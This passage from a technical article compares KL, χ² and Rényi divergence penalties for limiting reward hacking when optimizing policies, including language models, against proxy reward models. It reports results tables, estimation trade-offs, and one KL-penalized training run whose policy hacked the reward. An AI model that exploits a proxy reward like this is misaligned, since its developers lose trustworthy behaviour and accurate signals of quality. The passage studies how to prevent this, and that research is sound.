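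Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, choices | χ², choices | KL, visits | χ², visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
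| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same | same |

In the insulin test, nearly all of the improvement came from penalizing visits instead of choices. In the pandemic test, that change helped about as much as switching from KL to χ², and in the grid test the switch to χ² helped more. When the penalty counted only the states visited, KL did better than χ² in the pandemic test (−10.24 against −10.68). The researchers chose the best coefficients by the true reward, which a developer cannot see.

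### What carries over to a language model

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the divergence over choices equals the divergence over visits when a model reads one prompt and writes one response, so the last row of the table has no separate results for visits. The two can differ in long conversations or tool use, where other people and systems affect what the model sees next. Only the argument for χ² over KL applies to single responses.

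The argument is that KL grows linearly with the log-ratio, while χ² grows exponentially with it. A response that has become 22,000 times as likely counts as 10 in the average that defines KL and as about 22,000 in the one that defines χ². A χ² penalty therefore discourages a policy much more strongly from producing text that the base model would almost never write.

The language-model test used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a proxy reward model with 70 million, and a reward model with 8 billion in place of the true reward. At their best coefficients, χ² gained 0.57 over the base policy and KL gained 0.44. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 between KL runs. The clearer advantage of χ² was that it was easier to tune. Its median run beat the base policy at five of the nine coefficients tested, compared with two of nine for KL.

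The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained policies' answers with the base policy's. The trained policies' median win rate was 52.8% with χ² and 51.5% with KL. Win rates ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% across the five χ² runs and from 11.9% to 53.8% across the KL runs, so one KL run had hacked the reward even at the best coefficient. Five runs are too few to estimate how often such failures occur, and the win rates rely on an AI judge.

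Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested a wider family of penalties called Rényi divergences, indexed by an order α. KL is the limit as α approaches 1, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. They prove that capping a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Rewards in this class have finite variance, so the power-law counterexample to χ² lies outside it. However, their bound does not shrink to zero as the policies become identical, so it is of little use for small changes.

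They also found that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each penalty and scored its outputs with a stronger reward model. Under the KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under the penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off.

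All these runs used the same penalty coefficient. A Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders penalized any given policy at least as strongly as the lower ones. Some of their advantage may come from a stronger penalty, and tuning the coefficient separately for each order would show how much.

### What KL has in its favour

KL divergence is additive over tokens, so a training program can compute the penalty for each token and sum the results. χ² compounds across tokens. If each of 500 tokens has a χ² of 0.01 given the text before it, the χ² of the whole response is 144, while the sum of the per-token values is 5. Penalizing χ² token by token would therefore control a different quantity from the one in the theorem.

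KL also takes far fewer responses to estimate than χ². Suppose training has moved the policy by 5 nats through many small changes, so that the log-ratio is roughly normal. Estimating the KL divergence to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 40 responses from π1. Estimating χ² to within 10% takes about 2.2 million, because a few responses with enormous ratios determine the average. An estimate of χ² from only 40 responses would almost certainly be far too low.

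Laidlaw and colleagues ran into this problem in their tests outside language models. To keep training stable, they limited the penalty on any one action and left out the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². Training without the limit failed with numerical errors. But these fixes weaken the penalty on the extreme ratios that χ² is meant to penalize.

KL's weaker penalty on extreme ratios matters less when the agreement rate is near 90%. Bounding the KL divergence already limits the disagreement rate through the coin-flip bound, and bounding the χ² divergence adds little unless errors are rare.
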